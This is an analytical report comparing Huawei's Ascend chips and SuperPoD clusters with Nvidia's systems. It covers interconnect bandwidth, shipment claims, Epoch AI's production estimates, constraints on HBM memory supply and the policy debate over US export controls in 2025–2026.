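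In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the CloudMatrix 384, the cloud version of Huawei's Atlas 900 A3, with Nvidia's best rack at the time, the new GB200 NVL72. Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the peak computing power at 16-bit precision, 300 PFLOPS to Nvidia's 180. Huawei achieved this by using more than five times as many chips, and its system drew about four times the electricity, roughly 560 kilowatts to 145. Each operation therefore took about 2.3 times as much energy. SemiAnalysis did not think this would stop Huawei in China, where power is plentiful. Nvidia has since released faster systems.

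According to Epoch AI, the CloudMatrix 384's network was non-blocking, meaning that all 384 chips could send data at their full speed of 400 GB/s at the same time. Nvidia's 72-chip racks are also non-blocking. Huawei cannot do this for the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips, so distant chips have to share links. The advertised 2 TB/s, or 1 TB/s in each direction, is the speed of each chip's connection to the network, and data sent to a distant chip may travel more slowly.

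Suppose the links leaving a 1,024-chip pod can carry a quarter of what its chips can send. A few chips could still send data to another pod at full speed. If all 1,024 sent data at once, each would get only 0.25 TB/s, and many would sit idle. Software can avoid much of this delay by placing the parts of a job that communicate most on neighboring chips.

Epoch AI singles out wide expert parallelism, a way of running mixture-of-experts models, as a job that suits the design well. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores fewer experts and does less work. The chips exchange many messages, but the messages are tiny (96% are two bytes long, according to Huawei), so the speed of handling each message matters more than the link's bandwidth. Even for this job, the software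 has to keep most of the traffic local.

Huawei does not publish two figures that Epoch AI would need to judge the network as a whole. The first is bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, which would show how much the shared links slow the chips down. The second is pairwise bandwidth, the rate between two given chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems and that good engineering could narrow the gap in practice. It does not think that results from real workloads yet show that the SuperPoD makes up for its weaker chips.

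A week before Epoch AI published, Xu had told reporters that Nvidia's bandwidth fell from 1.8 TB/s inside a rack to 0.2 TB/s between racks, whereas UnifiedBus could provide 0.8 TB/s between racks. This is an advantage for jobs too large for one Nvidia rack. Xu's Nvidia figures match Epoch AI's for Blackwell if he was counting both directions. If he counted Huawei's the same way, an Ascend 950 has 2 TB/s of bandwidth in total but only 0.8 TB/s between cabinets. Its bandwidth would then also fall with distance, though much less than Nvidia's.

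In his keynote the same day, David Wang described a Huawei laboratory's simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, built either from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips or from ordinary eight-chip servers. With SuperPoDs, training used a share of the chips' peak computing power that was 2.75 times as high, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Wang also said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster. Eliminating a 40% share would make training only 1.67 times as fast. Communication would have to take up about 64% of training time to explain the 2.75-fold gain by itself, so either it took up much more time in the simulated servers than Wang's 40% suggests or the SuperPoDs saved time in other ways too. The simulation also doesn't show how SuperPoDs compare with Nvidia's systems, because it compared them with eight-chip servers and Nvidia's racks join 72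 chips.

### What Huawei has delivered

By September 2025, Huawei had shipped more than 300 of its 384-chip systems to over 20 customers, including internet, finance and electricity companies (Huawei, 2025). A year later, Wang and Xu both put the total above 1,000. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives a lower figure of over 750, which may be an older count.

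Huawei's two chairmen gave different impressions of the 950 systems on 17 September 2026. Wang said Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were already in commercial use at scale, but did not specify which 950 chip they used. Xu said SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing, and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. Both statements can be true if Wang meant systems with the 950PR, which Xu said Huawei had brought to market first, mainly for inference. Even then, "at scale" was a generous description, because Xu said the total supply of 950PRs was not very large. MiniMax was using 950DTs by December, but its reported results do not show how large its system was.

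The size of the new machines is a bigger problem for Xu's promise. Huawei showed the Atlas 950 at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, which *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) billed as the machine's first public display. That version had 1,024 chips, according to *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026). The system Huawei planned to exhibit in Jinan in October was the same size, with 16 cabinets, and ChinaTechNews says the architecture can support 8,192 chips. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in September that the 950 generation went up to 1,024 chips. Huawei may still have built a full-size machine for a customer, but the public evidence is for systems an eighth of that size.

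Jin's headline says the 1,024-chip version is several times faster than Nvidia's NVL144, but by Xu's ratio it is slower. If 8,192 chips have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, 1,024 chips have about 0.84 times.

ChinaTechNews also reports that latency across the system is 3 microseconds at best. Xu had promised 2.1 and said 3 was the limit of existing technology, though the reported and promised figures may measure different things. A 1,000-chip system runs for an average of 300 hours between hardware failures. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a system of 8,192 would have one about every 37 hours, and a SuperCluster of 520,000 about every 35 minutes. At that rate, a long training run would need software that can work around faults without restarting the run.

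In September 2026, Huawei was deploying and testing a first large SuperCluster with 256,000 chips, about half the number Xu had announced. Liao said that a cluster of roughly this size suited both the models China's leading laboratories would train over the next two years and the power available at a single site. At 1 PFLOPS per chip, it would have about 256 EFLOPS in FP8, less than the roughly 400 EFLOPS that Xu's comparison implies Colossus had in 2025.

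At the same conference, Wang launched a SuperPoD with 4,096 next-generation Ascend 960 chips and 8 EFLOPS in FP8. With half as many chips, it would match the computing power promised for the Atlas 950. It is also the first SuperPoD to use near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light about 5 centimeters from the chip. Huawei (2026) says 5,500 of these optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

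This machine is much smaller than the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 that Xu announced, but it probably does not replace that system. Huawei calls the new one the Atlas 960E, which suggests a separate model. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, reports that Huawei also presented the larger system at the 2026 conference, but the details match Xu's 2025 figures and may only repeat them. Shilov (2026) provides better evidence in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describing clusters of 15,488 chips that reach 120 EFLOPS. That is twice the FP4 figure Xu gave and almost exactly what 15,488 of the new 960PR chips would provide at 8 PFLOPS each. Huawei seems to have updated the larger design for the faster chip, which is not due until the third quarter of 2027.

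The smaller Atlas 960E SuperPoD makes the 15,488-chip SuperPoD less necessary. Huawei says it can connect up to 512,000 chips using 960E SuperPoDs, or a million with a more elaborate network, so it could build the million-chip SuperCluster Xu promised without making the larger system.

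## Whether Huawei can make enough chips

At the 2025 conference, Xu promised that SuperPoDs and SuperClusters, built with the manufacturing processes available in China, would meet the country's long-term demand for computing, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). A fast network helps existing chips work together, but the computing power a company adds in a year is still the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, it would have to make far more of them than Nvidia does to keep up, but it makes far fewer.

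### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI measures both companies' output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. For most chips, it divides the peak FP8 speed by the H100's 1.98 PFLOPS. For the 910C, which lacks FP8, it compares 16-bit speeds. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table splits the 1.5 million by memory source. The last column uses Epoch AI's method with Huawei's announced peak speeds.

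| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | not HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's expected total is 3.8% of that, because Nvidia would make about four times as many chips and its average chip would be about 6.6 times as powerful. With the 2026 mix of Ascends, Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips to match Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its total would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

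The real share could be a little lower. Huawei's 950DT machines run at 0.8 to 0.92 PFLOPS per chip in FP8, below the announced 1 PFLOPS. If every 950 ran at 0.8 PFLOPS, Huawei's total would be about 770,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4% of Nvidia's.

Half of the units are 950PRs, and the figure for those is Huawei's own target. In March, Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2026) cited two insiders who said Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of them that year. The insiders expected mass production to start in April, slightly later than Epoch AI assumes, and full shipments only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is weak confirmation, because Huawei's target for all its chips presumably includes its target for the 950PR. Xu's remark in September that the supply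 of 950PRs was not very large is also some reason to think Huawei will miss that target.

### Enough dies, too little memory

About 43% of the computing power in the table depends on foreign memory. Many of the 910Cs also contain foreign logic dies. Epoch AI says Huawei got around the sanctions in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

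SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that Huawei would use up its TSMC dies within nine months, but that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of the year to replace them. It expected SMIC's output at 7 nm and below to be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

A rough calculation supports this. The 950's dies are an estimated 400 mm² each, so a standard wafer fits about 140. At the 35% yield used earlier as an illustration, about 50 of them would work. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need 2.14 million dies, or about 3,600 wafers a month, which is 6% of SMIC's estimated capacity in 2026. SMIC has other customers and its yields may be worse, but Ascend production could grow a lot before logic dies become the limit.

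HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies bought heavily before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated 13 million stacks, of which 10.4 million went to Huawei. The 910B, an older Ascend, takes four stacks and the 910C takes eight. Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, these chips used up 7.6 million stacks. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. It expects the stockpile to run out that year.

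Huawei can't put the old stacks in the 950DT, which needs larger and faster ones. It depends on smugglers or Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT, for those. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026) reported that CXMT was preparing limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. Only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. Both accounts could be true if the early output was mostly samples.

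*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer. This casts doubt on the part of Epoch AI's estimate that counts 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which would need almost a million good stacks. Either many of those chips will arrive in 2027, or Huawei is using more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumed.

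The next chip, the Ascend 960DT, may depend on foreign memory even more. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers the 960DT would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to find it themselves. Both memory makers say they comply with US export rules. The report describes one way around the rules, in which packaging firms attach HBM to a processor too weak to be useful, because whether the rules restrict a package depends on its processor. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no figures for how much memory is smuggled. If it is right about the 960DT, Huawei could finish the design early in 2027, as it now plans, and still complete few chips. Each 960DT needs 288 GB of memory,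 three times as much as each 950DT in the estimate.

### 2028 and 2030

In its main forecast, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rise from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller manufacturer, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

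Epoch AI divides the gap into usable HBM and the computing power each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

- **2026:** Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times.
- **2028:** Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM but gets 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times.

More Chinese memory would therefore help Huawei less than it might seem, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

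The forecast leaves out chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR. In 2026, Chinese HBM supports only 120,000 H100-equivalents, but adding the 950PRs brings the total from Chinese memory to about 500,000. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it would use memory like the 950PR's again before 2030. But the revised roadmap includes the 960PR, whose memory has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so Huawei may well be planning another chip without conventional HBM. If so, the 2028 forecast could be several times too low, though even four times the forecast would be only about 4% of Nvidia's output.

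Epoch AI's estimate is also sensitive to assumptions about timing. It treats SemiAnalysis's figures as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of each year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They should matter less by 2028, when production is growing more slowly in percentage terms.

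The smuggling figures are the weakest, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It took the monthly revenues of two distributors of Samsung products, both of which allegedly smuggle HBM, and counted anything unusually high as smuggling. It converted that money into memory at $15 per GB and assumed that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. The extra revenue could have come from legal sales, and the estimate leaves out any other smugglers. The price may also be out of date. A Shenzhen broker quoted in Stan's article said a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Even if each unit holds 36 GB, that is more than $110 per GB. If the distributors charged that much, the same revenue would correspond to less than a seventh as much memory.

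Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese manufacturers. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB and around $300 billion at the Shenzhen price.

In a rough calculation for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese manufacturers process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some estimates of China's total capacity in 2030 are much lower, at 1.4 million. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei's newer specifications for the Ascend 980 would barely change this estimate, because the memory is the same as Epoch AI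 assumed and the FP8 speed is only 10% lower than Epoch AI's FP4 assumption implies.

### How the estimates have changed

Estimates of Huawei's production have risen sharply. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, according to McGuire, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. In September, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of 600,000 910Cs for 2026, about twice the 2025 level, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* points out that the figures included dies Huawei already had in stock. They therefore overstate what its factories would make in the year.

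In December 2025, McGuire used 400,000 chips as a middle estimate for 2025 and 800,000 as a deliberately high one. Nine months later, Epoch AI adopted 800,000 as its median estimate. If Epoch AI is right, the Commerce Department's estimate was too low by a factor of four, though the department may not have counted chips with TSMC dies.

McGuire's conclusion has held up better than the chip counts. McGuire estimates that if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would have 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With half as many chips, it would have under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 fall between these two cases, at 1.5 million chips and a share of just under 4%. Both analyses use the companies' roadmaps and SemiAnalysis's research, so they are not fully independent. But even if the estimates of Huawei's production were off by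 a factor of two or three, Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made Huawei sound much more threatening when he called it a "formidable" competitor in the week of Xu's 2025 keynote, according to *Huawei Unveils AI Supercluster, Nvidia Founder Sees Huawei as "Formidable"* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huang had just learned that Beijing had reportedly told Chinese companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also stands to gain if Washington believes that export controls mainly help its rivals. Huawei can still be a formidable competitor for Chinese customers even if it makes a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

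### The argument over export controls

ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* says McGuire analyzed the same question at the US National Security Council in 2024. McGuire used Huawei's roadmap to defend the export controls, because it included no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. A week before McGuire's analysis appeared, the Trump administration had announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, partly because it feared that Huawei was catching up. McGuire argued that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimate implies that they would provide more than three times the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

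Opponents of strict controls argue that the controls push China to replace American chips. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, said in May that they had sped up China's efforts to close the gap, and that American companies needed sales abroad to pay for their next products. According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, the Trump administration also argues that if Washington bans every chip above a fixed level of performance, Huawei can take the whole Chinese market once it passes that level. A sliding scale would instead let Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei improves. The rules would then loosen as Huawei followed its roadmap, and the revised dates bring its first chip to outperform the H200 forward to early 2027.

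The two sides are partly making different comparisons. McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia, while ITIF compares China's progress with what it might have been without controls. Huawei could be far behind Nvidia and still be more advanced than if its customers had been free to buy Nvidia's chips. According to IEEE ComSoc, Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics concluded from Huawei's production target in 2025 that the company had made real progress in working around the controls but was stuck at 7 nm and dependent on foreign memory.

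The sliding-scale argument is weakened by its assumption that Huawei can fill any gap Nvidia leaves. To do that, Huawei needs enough production capacity as well as a comparable chip. As long as it sells every chip it can make, an extra H200 in China mostly adds to the country's computing power and displaces few Ascends. The long-term case for substitution is stronger. Scarcity gives Chinese laboratories a reason to adapt their software to Ascend, and gives CXMT a reason to produce HBM at yields that would normally be unprofitable. Loosening the controls might not reverse this, since Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, though McGuire thinks its refusal of some chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

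### Sales and shortages in 2026

Demand for Ascend chips was strong in 2026. By late August the 910C had sold out in China, though Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). The Straits Times put the increase at 60%. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, the 950DT would offer just over half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

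Xu told reporters on 17 September that Huawei could not meet demand even within China, so it had no plans for a full international expansion and would supply only a few customers abroad, 芯智讯 reports. He said the use of Ascends for training would depend more on supply than on Huawei's efforts to persuade laboratories. He blamed a worldwide shortage of components such as memory and optical modules, and expected global supply to catch up with demand around 2029, perhaps later in China. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called this a "candid admission". Xu's forecast also gives a date for the 2025 promise, at least three years after the first of the new chips.

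Ascend chips have become popular, but the totals are still small, even in the largest reported order. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At their announced speed, they would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, roughly as much as 21,000 of Nvidia's average 2026 chips. DeepSeek intends to use them to run its models. It and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips.

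Xu also claimed in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market. He said data on Nvidia's share was hard to get and that the comparison came from figures Huawei had collected. He gave no percentages and did not say whether he was counting chips, revenue or computing power.

The claim is plausible, because Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China. If Huawei sold its entire 2026 output there, Nvidia would have to sell about 880,000 H200s in the country to match it in computing power, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. Huawei could therefore lead in China by a wide margin even though Nvidia is expected to produce 26 times as much computing power overall that year, most of it for customers elsewhere. Market share in China also leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which McGuire says American rules still allowed at the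 end of 2025.
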